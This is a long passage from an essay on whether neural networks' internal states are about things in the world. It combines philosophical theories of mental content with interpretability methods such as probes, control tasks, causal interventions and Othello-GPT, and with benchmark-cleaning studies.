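If we look at how the rest of the network uses the unit, we can say that it represents cows, because turning it on led to a correct label only when there was a cow. The unit then misrepresents an empty meadow as containing a cow. If we look instead at what turns the unit on, we can say that it represents green ground. It then represents the meadow correctly, and the mistake happens when the last layer converts green ground into "cow". A sceptic could also say that the unit represents whatever the annotators called a cow, since training would have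 rewarded the network just as readily for labelling yaks as cows if the annotators had done so.

### The disjunction problem

Jerry Fodor called the general difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose a person's "horse" state responds to horses and also, on dark nights, to cows. We want to say that the person is mistaken about the cows, but the state correlates better with "horse or cow on a dark night" than with horses. If that disjunction were the state's content, the person would never be wrong.

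Dretske once suggested that a state gets its content from whatever it correlates with while the system is learning, and that mistakes can happen only afterwards. A network's learning clearly ends when its weights stop changing, so the suggestion suits networks better than people. Fodor objected that what would have triggered the state during learning also matters. Late in training, an empty meadow would have turned on the cow unit, so the unit already correlated with green ground, with or without a cow. Someone could reply that training on such a meadow would have corrected the unit, but that would have produced a different network, so it doesn't tell us what the unit in this one represents.

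The usual example in this debate is a frog that snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things when cells in its eye respond to them. In its pond these are mostly flies, but it will also snap at a pellet. As Cojocariu describes the case, frogs survived if their detectors reliably tracked flies and went hungry if the detectors misfired. The reliable detectors also tracked small, dark, moving things, so when a frog swallows a pellet, it is unclear whether the frog has mistaken the pellet for food or correctly detected something small, dark and moving.

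Millikan answers that a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. She thinks the frog's visual state represents food because the systems that use it, which aim the tongue and digest the catch, helped past frogs survive only when the catch was food. Neander answers that the state represents a small, dark, moving thing, because the detecting cells have the function of responding to those features and biologists explain frog vision in those terms. On her account, a healthy frog makes no visual error when it snaps at a pellet, though a frog would make one if its damaged cells fired at nothing.

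Fodor thought that natural selection could not determine whether a frog represents flies or small dark things. If all the small dark things in the pond are flies, the frog gets the same number of meals under either description.

The standard reply uses a toy described by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Balls of several sizes fall through layers of holes, and only the smallest, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, because their colour has no effect on whether they fall through. Selection can thus distinguish between two features that always occur together if only one of them has an effect. In the training of the cow unit, both the green ground and the cow had an effect. The green ground turned the unit on, and the cow was why a person had written "cow". We therefore can't use Sober's distinction to determine which of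 them the unit represents.

If Millikan's approach is right, the grass-reliant network has a state about cows but is bad at detecting them. This is awkward for anyone who hoped the representational criterion would exclude the network. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has if we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. A biologist can explain how a frog feeds without choosing between "food" and "small dark thing". But we wanted the theory to settle whether a labelling network's state is about the animal or the grass.

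Schweizer is more pessimistic. He counts the disjunction problem among the issues that any strong theory of representation must resolve, and he thinks all attempts at one have fallen far short. He concludes that we should stop defining minds by their content. On his view, we can describe the unit as representing cows or grass, whichever is more useful, and there is no further fact about which description is correct.

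### Fodor's alternative

Fodor's own theory, which does not depend on history, is that a state means "cow" if cows cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because cows do. He called this asymmetric dependence. A horse on a dark night can make someone think "cow" because it looks like a cow. If cows no longer produced the thought, such horses would not either. But if better lighting stopped the horses from producing it, cows still would.

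In the grass-reliant network, the dependence is reversed. The unit stays on if we remove the cow from the meadow and turns off if we move the cow to a beach. Cows turn it on only because they are standing on green ground, so on Fodor's theory the unit represents green ground.

The unit may represent even less than green ground, because green ground can turn it on only by producing certain pixels. By the same reasoning, the unit might mean "many green pixels in the lower half of the image". Fodor answered this objection for people by pointing out that no fixed list of sensory patterns connects an animal with the thought of it. We can recognise a cow by its outline, its moo or its hoofprints, and we might later learn other ways. That answer doesn't apply to a unit that responds to a single pattern, but it does suggest that a state is more plausibly about cows if cows can turn it on in many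 independent ways.

Critics have asked where the asymmetric dependence comes from. The thought's link to horses on dark nights may depend on its link to cows because the thought already means "cow". If so, the dependence cannot explain the meaning.

### Grounding through fine-tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the requirements of information and selection to argue that some language models have referentially grounded states. The information can reach a model indirectly, because people perceive things and write about them, and the model learns from what they write. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. On this argument, language models are connected to the world through a similar chain.

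The selection requirement is harder to meet. During pre-training, the main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or part of a word. Success depends only on the text, so this training seems to give the model's states no function concerning anything beyond the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning can supply such a function. People rank answers to the same question by standards that include truthfulness. A separate model learns to predict these rankings, and further training adjusts the language model to produce answers predicted to rank highly. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so if a state persists because it helps the model give true answers, its function is to carry information about the world. It misrepresents when it contributes to a false answer.

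They suggest more tentatively that pre-training alone may be enough in restricted domains. A model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed states that track the board position, because the position determines which moves are legal.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument implies that a system's states can be grounded without a camera or a body, and that having them doesn't guarantee grounding. They consider CLIP, a model trained to predict which captions belonged with which images in its training data, a poor candidate for grounding because this training gave its states no function that concerns the world beyond the data. They make a similar point about SayCan, a robot system in which a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps. Whether or not the robot finds the apple, the result never changes the language model's weights.

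More recent robots may be different. In RT-2, a single model learns to convert images and instructions directly into actions, so training favours states that help it act successfully. In their 2026 reflections on the argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention Google's Gemini Robotics as a system whose training connects perception, action and success.

The cow network falls between CLIP and a fine-tuned language model. Like CLIP, it learned to match images with words that people supplied. But the people who labelled its photographs were answering a question about what was there, so whether a label was correct depended on the world, much as the truth of an answer does. It is hard to see why training on answers ranked by their truth would give a model's states a function that concerns the world, but training on accurate captions would not.

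The argument has a bigger limitation for labelling, because it shows at most that a state has the function of tracking something in the world, not which feature it tracks. People who reward true answers usually see only the answers. If they ask how many legs a mammal has, the true answer is nearly always four, so rewarding it would strengthen a habit of answering "four" as readily as an ability to count. Fine-tuning for truth in effect applies the behavioural criterion during training, and a model can still meet that criterion by tracking a proxy feature.

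### Contents unlike ours

Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask whether theories developed for animals are right for networks. They think a suitable theory should separate content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify which states have content, and help predict what happens when someone changes those states. In systems that combine a language model with memory and tools, it is unclear whether the model or the whole system has the content.

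If a network's states have contents that match no human concept, this changes what counts as an error. Suppose the cow unit tracks a fine texture in cow hide that people can't see, and someone adds this texture to a picture of a bus. The network wrongly outputs "cow". But if the unit represents the texture, its response is correct, and the mistake is in our translation of it as "cow".

### Does the link to the world have to be direct?

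Harnad replied to an early version of the argument in *Vector Grounding?*, although he says he only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract. He accepts that a blind person can learn a lot about colour from sighted people. But he thinks this works because the blind person already has many words grounded in their own experience, and uses them to understand what the others say. In his view, someone else's experience can't replace that starting set of words.

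This weakens the comparison with uranium. A person who has never encountered uranium has handled metal and felt heavy things, whereas a text-only model has no direct contact with anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from biological cases, but they don't think it deprives the model's states of content. In their view, the grounding problem is whether the states have meaning of their own, and other people are part of how the states came to have that meaning.

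The cow network receives light from actual cows through a camera. It would still not meet Harnad's standard, because it can't physically handle anything and recognises cows only on grass.

Cojocariu objects to the selection requirement instead. He argues that theories based on selection became credible through cases like the frog, which goes hungry if it is wrong. Nothing similar happens to a language model. Human raters approve or reject its answers, and he concludes that its history is connected to the world through theirs. The same applies to the cow network, whose weights changed only because a person had written "cow". But children learn the word from adults too. Cojocariu can reply that a child was already familiar with cows before learning the word, as he thinks a cat is familiar with mice. That reply would make his objection much the same as Harnad's, because it would no longer be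 about other people supplying the feedback.

### Swampman

If a state's content depends on its history, the states of a system with no history have no content. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks home and talks to Davidson's friends as Davidson would. But neither evolution nor learning shaped his brain, so selection-based theories imply that his thoughts aren't about anything. According to *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, philosophers in an informal survey who were otherwise sympathetic to such theories said this implication was their most important reason for not accepting them.

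David Papineau replies that a theory of content is an empirical discovery, like the discovery that water is H₂O. He therefore thinks our intuitions about Swampman count for little, just as intuition can't show that some other liquid is water. Dretske imagines a storm that assembles a copy of his Toyota. The needle on the copy's fuel gauge moves as the tank empties, but nothing gave it the function of showing the fuel level, so Dretske thinks it doesn't represent the level.

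*Teleosemantics and Swampman* develops this second reply. Most philosophers already agree that Swampman can't think about Davidson's mother, because he has never met her. The paper extends this to all his concepts by comparing the brain to a machine that takes moulds of objects and produces scale models of them. A model hat represents the hat that served as its template. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob doesn't represent Elvis, because he was not its template. Swampman's states have no templates. They happen to match Davidson's house, so he can find the door, and we may describe him as having thoughts about the house because that helps us predict what he will do. But if one of his states matches elms and beeches equally well, nothing makes it a mistaken thought about elms.

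The example is easy to adapt to networks, because their weights are only a list of numbers. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the trained cow network. The two networks would label every photograph identically, but selection-based theories would assign content only to the trained one. They would also assign content to an ordinary copy of the trained network, because its weights exist as a result of training favouring the original's, much as a newborn animal's heart gets its function from the hearts of its ancestors. Informational theories and Fodor's theory would treat all three networks alike.

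An engineer predicting how the random network will label photographs can ignore its lack of training history, because its labels depend only on its weights and the input. An actual network's training history is useful evidence about which features the network responds to, but this doesn't show that the history is part of what makes the network's states represent anything.

### Is training a form of selection?

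Even a trained network may lack the kind of history these theories require. Natural selection works on a population in which some variants leave more copies than others, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights of a single network a little at a time.

Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that training more clearly involves learning than selection. They reply that engineers select among designs for AI systems, as they do for other artefacts, and that on some theories, including Shea's, learning is enough to establish functions. The second reply seems reasonable, because gradient descent changes a weight according to its effect on the error. A weight's past effects therefore help explain its present value, as the past effects of hearts explain why animals have them.

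It also makes functions very common. In a comment on the reflections, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers tune ordinary industrial controllers until their internal states guide them to success, and he asks how a language model is different. A defender of selection could accept that a well-tuned controller has states with very simple contents. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate content from understanding and consciousness, so accepting this wouldn't commit the defender to thinking that the controller has a mind.

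Something can survive training without having an effect that training favoured. In the car with merged concepts, the "pedestrian" value is always "no". The car still stops and goes correctly, so training does not push the value to change. But training has not favoured the value for carrying information either, so by that standard the value represents nothing.

The car's designers intended its "pedestrian" value to detect pedestrians. Dretske distinguishes between functions that people assign, as with a fuel gauge, and functions that a system acquires through evolution or learning. Judged by its assigned function, the "pedestrian" value is like a gauge stuck at empty, and it misrepresents the road whenever someone is crossing. In the car with swapped names, people assigned each value the function of tracking one feature, but it acquired the function of tracking the other. Only acquired functions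 can ground a state, since grounding must not depend on an outside interpreter. But assigned functions explain why the reasons the car gives its passengers are false.

### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

Functionalists use "function" to mean what a state does in the system now, while representationalists such as Millikan and Neander use it to mean what the state is supposed to do because of its history. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* combines both senses in one theory. It supposes that a person has an inner model of a kitchen sink, with parts that stand for the positions of the taps and the temperature of the water. When the senses set the tap positions and the model fills in the temperature, the person has a belief. When the process starts from what the person needs and the model fills in how the taps ought to be, the person has a desire. The model's current role makes the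 state a belief or a desire, and its history makes it about a sink. On this theory, Swampman, who has no such history, still has beliefs and desires, but none of his beliefs is true or false.

A causal-role functionalist who includes links to the world in a state's role can also agree with much of the informational account. The two views disagree about whether tracking a feature is enough for a state to be about it, and neither has to appeal to history. The table compares the verdicts on whether each of five systems has states about the intended features. In the table, causal role includes links to the world, and selection covers only acquired functions.

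| System | Behavioural | Causal-role | Informational | Selection-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table for digits | yes, its labels are always right | no, each row works separately | yes, the label varies with the digit | no, people wrote every row |
| Grass-reliant cow classifier | no, it fails on beaches | no, grass causes the state | no, it tracks green ground | disputed: cows on Millikan's approach, green ground on Neander's |
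| Car with merged concepts | yes, it always stops correctly | no, it has only a state for "reason to stop" | no, it tracks only "reason to stop" | no, training favoured only "reason to stop" |
| Car with swapped names | yes, it always stops correctly | yes, under the wrong names | yes, under the wrong names | yes, under the wrong names |
| Text-only X-ray answerer | yes on the benchmark, but it can't take an X-ray | perhaps about diseases, not about the X-ray | only what the question gives away | perhaps about diseases, if rewarding right answers is enough |

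The first "yes" for the lookup table and the "yes" answers for the two cars assume that we ask these systems only to label and drive. A behaviourist who also asked for reasons would find that both cars sometimes give wrong reasons.

Some of these disagreements matter in practice. The behavioural account does not distinguish the merged car from one with the intended concepts, but the other accounts imply that the merged car's values will fail under a new rule that treats pedestrians and red lights differently. The ambulance example shows why someone might care about this prediction.

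The dispute about the cow classifier is closer to a dispute about words. Followers of Millikan and followers of Neander can agree about what turns the unit on, what training rewarded and how the network will label a cow on a beach. They disagree about whether the error lies in the unit or the last layer when the network labels an empty meadow "cow". An engineer could fix the problem in either place. For the same reason, calling the unit "grounded in cows" tells us little unless we also know what turns it on.

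The disagreement about history is substantive, but it doesn't affect predictions once we know how a network works. The trained network and its random double will always give the same labels, so testing them on photographs could not show that only one of them has states about the world.

Whether the X-ray answerer's concepts are grounded depends on whether a connection to the world through other people's words is enough. This is also a substantive disagreement, and the answer would apply to every model that learns only from text. If the connection is enough, the model may have states about pneumonia in general, as someone who has only read about it does. Its answer about a particular patient would still stay the same if someone swapped the patient's X-ray for another and left the question unchanged.

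## Can looking inside the model settle the question?

Most verdicts in that table depend on what a network's internal states respond to, which researchers can investigate directly. They can record every number an artificial network computes while it labels a photograph, and they can change any of those numbers and let the computation continue. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that nobody has this kind of access to a brain. But the numbers are unlabelled, so researchers still need a way to find out which of them, if any, carry information about cows.

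### Probes and control tasks

The usual tool is a probe, like those that researchers used to look for mirages and extra legs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, predicts a feature y from the pattern of activity h in one layer:

y ~ softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A contains a row of weights for each possible answer, b adds a constant to each answer's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the probe is right about new photographs, the layer contains information about the feature.

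But a probe also learns from labels. A large enough probe could learn to detect cows from a camera's raw pixels, and that wouldn't show that the camera had the concept of a cow. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the internal states preserve the whole input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

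Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task to measure how much the probe could do by itself. Their probes read the states of ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. In the real task, the probe had to label each word with its part of speech, choosing from 45 tags. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "the" might always count as a plural noun. The random tags follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. All three probes below read the same layer of ELMo.

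| Probe | Real task, % | Control task, % | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn nearly all the random tags, so its accuracy of 97.3 per cent is weak evidence about ELMo. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better with random answers (93.0 per cent) than with the real ones (92.3 per cent).

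Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can recognise the word itself more easily from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise.

Low selectivity does not prove that the feature is missing from the states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says only that we then cannot tell whether the probe used the feature or something spurious. The control score also depends on ELMo's states, because the probe has to recognise each word from them before it can recall the word's random tag. This mattered in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), whose own method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By this measure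 it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

A control also has to address the particular shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states led to the right answer more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state came. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still did better than their controls.

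The probe that distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals would need a control for traces of editing. Researchers could have the image generator edit a part of a four-legged animal other than the legs. If the probe also picked out those pictures, it might have been detecting the editing rather than the number of legs.

No control of this kind helps when two features always occur together. In the original 1,000 photographs of cows on pasture and camels on sand, a probe for cows and a probe for green ground would be trained on the same labels, so they would be the same probe. Researchers can find out which feature the states track only by adding photographs that show one feature without the other.

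### From information to use

A selective probe shows that a feature is present in a network's states, but the network may not use it. For example, the unit that responded to hooves but had a weight of zero would pass any probing test. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) therefore proposed three conditions for a state to represent a property in a task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. These conditions resemble those in philosophical theories of content, but Harding designed them for researchers who study language models.

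Probes with suitable controls address the first condition. Researchers test the second with interventions, changing the state and observing whether the output changes as predicted.

Geiger and colleagues explain interventions with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm for this has three variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second does, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

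Suppose a network receives two diamonds, then a smiling face and a frowning one. B₁ should be 1 and B₂ should be 0, so the answer is "no". Researchers then run the network on an input with two smiling faces, record the state they think corresponds to B₂, and copy it into the first run. If the network uses that state as the algorithm uses B₂, its answer will change to "yes", even though the faces in the input still don't match. If the answer stays the same, the network may not be using the state, or it may have the same information somewhere else. An advantage of copying is that the network only receives states that real inputs produce.

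Formally, a network L carries out an algorithm H if, for every relevant intervention i,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation is finished. The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates each intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The equation requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Geiger and others had earlier tested a network that had learned the matching task and could do it with new objects. No neuron or group of neurons corresponded to B₁ or B₂. They found the match only after rotating the space of activity in one layer, so that each new variable was a weighted mixture of many neurons.

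Testing whether a state can misrepresent is harder. Suppose the network wrongly treats one particular pair of different faces as a match. We could say that its B₂ state misrepresents the faces, or that the network perfectly follows another algorithm, in which the variable means "a match, or this particular pair". This is the disjunction problem again, and every intervention would have the same result under either description. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer the simpler algorithm because it predicts more, or because the larger system tends to correct such errors. A network with fixed weights doesn't correct its errors, so only the first reason could apply.

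*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so a test for representations doesn't need to mention errors. This makes the test easier to complete, but one reason to ask what a state is about is to find out what would count as a mistake.

An intervention on the cow network would have the same problem. If we turn on the unit for green ground while the network processes a camel, the output changes to "cow", which shows that the network uses the unit. The change doesn't show whether the unit is about cows or grass, because we learn only how the unit affects the output and nothing new about what turns it on.

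### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known example of these methods is Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A player captures a line of the opponent's discs by enclosing it between a new disc and one of their own already on the board. Kenneth Li and others trained the model on lists of moves from an enormous number of computer-generated games. It never received the rules or a picture of the board.

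A model could do this by memorising which moves tend to follow which, so Li and others trained probes to read from its internal states whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, but probes with a hidden layer did well. Since the moves determine the position, a probe with a hidden layer might have computed the position itself. The same probes did much worse on an untrained copy of the network, which suggests that their success depended on what the network had learned in training.

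The researchers then changed the internal state so that the probe classified one disc as the other colour. The model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the model uses the internal state to predict moves, because the list of moves it was given had not changed. It is also a fairly clear case of misrepresentation, because the altered state no longer matched the game that had been played.

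Neel Nanda and others later found that linear probes work if they distinguish the discs of the player whose turn it is from the opponent's discs, instead of black discs from white ones. Players alternate, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, and the earlier flexible probes had presumably learned to do so. Those probes did read out colour, the feature the researchers had named, but the model's states more directly expressed whether each disc belonged to the player about to move.

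Another group examined how the model works out the position and concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics". *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule covers only part of one row and ignores who owned those discs before, so it can't be right in every position. The model apparently combines many such rules to get the right board.

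This is consistent with the earlier finding, because a state can track whether a disc is on B4 even if the network computes it in a clumsy way, just as a person can know the date from a calendar that someone corrects by hand each month. But the clumsy computation gives us less reason to expect the state to stay accurate in unusual positions, and people often expect that when they say a model represents the board.

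In 2025, Wu and others looked for where language models form links between words and things. Their training data used separate tokens for a thing in the surroundings and for the word that people say, so a model had to learn that the "book" on the table goes with the spoken "book". The link developed mainly in the middle layers. There, attention heads, which carry information from one position in the input to another, gathered information about the surroundings to predict the word. Transformers and state-space models, two common network designs, developed the link, but an older design called a unidirectional LSTM did not. In the text version of the experiment, however, the surroundings were also a sequence of tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière call a link between two tokens relational grounding, so we would need further evidence that either token refers to a book.

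### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues tested whether good outputs guarantee good internal organisation, which would make looking inside unnecessary. They used networks simple enough for people to see everything they do. Each network draws a single image. It receives a pixel's coordinates, x and y, and its distance from the centre, d = √(x² + y²), and outputs the pixel's colour. When the researchers run the network on every pixel, the resulting picture shows its output for every possible input. They can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture.

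One of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and an algorithm varied the parents' networks to produce the next 15. Nobody set a target, but one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged that network into layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network, with the same arrangement of neurons but random starting weights, in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures are practically identical.

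The two networks' neurons behave differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. A network can produce symmetry in a simple way with a neuron that computes a bell curve of x, which gives the same result for x and −x. In the trained network, the neurons form an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only at the final output.

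When Kumar and colleagues turned single weights of the bred network up and down, the skull's mouth opened or one eye winked, and the picture still looked like a skull. Changing a weight in the trained network only distorted the image. They call the trained network's organisation "fractured", because separate parts of the network do the same job, and "entangled", because changing one feature disturbs others.

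The trained network might only look disordered, as Geiger's matching network did until the researchers rotated its space of activity. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by viewing the activity along other axes and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered and the bred one did not. They found the same contrast with two other images. They chose their published examples to show both networks at their best, but they have released the complete set.

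An input-output functionalist would have to treat the two networks as equivalent. Their outputs differ only after someone alters the networks or trains them further, much as the driving network's merged concepts caused no errors until it was used in an ambulance. But the experiment is about how the networks organise their representations, not what those representations refer to. Neither network has had any contact with a skull, so even the bred network's tidy "mouth" neuron is not grounded in mouths.

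Kumar and colleagues only hypothesise that large models are fractured in the same way, and their evidence comes mostly from behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but was wrong in all three when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests that it didn't use one procedure for all addition, though six trials are not many. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake. Kumar and colleagues accept that its procedures may have merged into one, but it may also just have enough separate procedures to cover the common cases. We can't tell which from its answers alone.

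### When the geometry matches

Researchers can compare the whole arrangement of a model's states with the arrangement of things in the world, instead of looking for one feature at a time. Piantadosi and Hill cite studies of colour words that do this, and Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how they worked. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour names with their RGB codes, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, and it did well when asked for the codes of other names. Abdou and others compared models' states with a colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people.

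A matching arrangement does not determine what the states refer to. Four states that stand for north, east, south and west can be assigned to the four directions in 4! = 24 ways, and 8 of these keep opposite directions opposite and neighbouring directions next to each other. The relations among the states don't determine which of the 8 is correct. Patel and Pavlick's results fit this. They described small grids in text and gave GPT-3 examples of direction words. GPT-3 could use the words correctly even when the whole world had been rotated, because the examples, rather than the arrangement of the words, established which way was north.

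Most subjects are less symmetrical than a compass, so their structure narrows the possibilities much further. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review many experiments that compare separately trained models. In one, Schnaus and others matched a vision model's states to a language model's without any examples of images paired with words. They used the match to classify pictures from ten categories and were right 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In another, Aho and others gave a simulated learner about 21 words already linked to images. By comparing relations to these known words and images, it matched two new words with two new images correctly about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With 83 known words, it was right about 90 per cent of the time.

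Geometry is therefore evidence about which word goes with which image. But Ramidi and Scharp argue against the stronger idea that models converge because they are recovering the underlying structure of reality. Huh and others call this idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. One of Ramidi and Scharp's objections uses dragons. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, the corresponding words are close together in Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. The geometry matches across all three, even though there are no dragons for it to refer to. In this case, the models share patterns in how people write and draw.

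### Matching a network to any algorithm

Interventions test causes, so they seem to be safer evidence than geometry. But their results also depend on τ, the translation between the network's states and the algorithm's variables, and researchers choose which translations to allow.

Geiger and colleagues use a second circuit for the matching task to show what can go wrong. As before, the variable D₁ records whether the first pair matches. The circuit computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four items and outputs it. No part of the circuit records whether the second pair matches. But that pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so a translation can define B₂ as whether they are equal. Under this translation, the circuit counts as carrying out the original algorithm. But no single state corresponds to B₂, so researchers would have to rewire part of the circuit to set it to a chosen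 value. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would really want to say that the circuit follows the original algorithm.

Sutter and others proved a much more general result in 2025. Under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be as complicated as we like. They also demonstrated this with language models whose weights were random. These models could not do the task, but a flexible enough translation made them pass every intervention test for an algorithm that solves it. This is the causal version of Hewitt and Liang's problem, since the translation, like a large probe, can perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

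Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, partly because later layers can easily read information in linear form. But this restriction could miss states that a network uses. Csordás and others trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and the networks stored the symbols in a form that no linear translation could recover. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pre-trained language model. They think the choice of translations should depend on what we want the explanation to do, and especially on whether it predicts how the network will behave with new inputs.

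By that standard, a translation that fits a random network has no value, because it was built to reproduce results researchers already had. A simple translation found using some photographs would be much better evidence if it also worked on very different ones.

### Good states behind bad answers

A model can also give wrong labels despite having good internal states. The model that answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal may be an example, if the probe of its vision encoder really detected the legs.

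Fu and others found stronger evidence in 2025 by comparing vision-language models with their own vision encoders on tasks that depend on looking closely, such as judging depth or finding the same point in two pictures. The researchers got good results when they read the answers directly from the encoder's states, but the complete models did far worse, in some cases hardly better than chance. The visual information was still available in later layers. The main problem was that the language model failed to use it and often relied on what it had learned from text.

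A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model has no state that tracks the feature. It is less clear whether such a state represents depth. By Harding's conditions, it doesn't represent depth in the task the model failed, because the model didn't use the information, but it could in another task where the model does. *Representation in large language models* describes this dependence on the task as a poor fit for a general account of representation. It is convenient for an engineer, though, who could train a small classifier on the encoder's states to judge depth and ignore the language model's answers.

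## Can stricter tests of behaviour close the loophole?

Researchers need new inputs to find out what activates a state inside a model, because intervening on the state shows only how it affects the output. Tests of behaviour supply those inputs, and they also work on models whose weights are private. But each kind of test rules out only some forms of the loophole.

### Taking the image away

The simplest form of the loophole is a correct answer that doesn't depend on the image. Asadi and colleagues try to exclude such answers with B-Clean, which filters a benchmark for a particular group of models. Each model first answers every question without the images. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right, and test the models on the rest with the images. They can also train a text-only model and delete the questions it answers correctly.

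They applied B-Clean, without the optional step, to three models. It removed about three quarters of each benchmark. The table shows percentage accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
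| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed in first place throughout, while the other two models swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that clues in the text had inflated the original rankings. That may be right, but the new gaps between those two models are only about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, so the swaps could also be due to chance.

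Lucky guesses also account for much of the deletion. If three models guess at random among four options, at least one of them will be right on 1 − (3/4)³ = 58 per cent of the questions. With five options, the figure is 49 per cent. With three models, B-Clean would therefore delete about half of a benchmark even if the text contained no clues to the answers. With ten models guessing among four options, it would delete 94 per cent.

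Every model got the remaining questions wrong without the image. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would therefore score 0 on them, not the 20 or 25 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent on MicroVQA, which is below chance. This could happen if it often repeated the same wrong answers. Asadi and colleagues warn that the new scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

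Testing a classifier with and without the image does not rule out reliance on proxy features within the image. Removing a photograph of a horse removes both the horse and the copyright tag. A classifier that relies on the tag would therefore fail without the photograph and succeed with it, just as one that relies on the horse would.

### Training a model to decline

Another approach is to train a model to refuse when the image does not support an answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, begin by explaining why ordinary training does not produce such refusals. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. If A is the answer, V the image and Q the question, the average penalties of the best model that ignores images and the best model that uses them differ by

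L(ignores image) − L(uses image) = I(A; V | Q)

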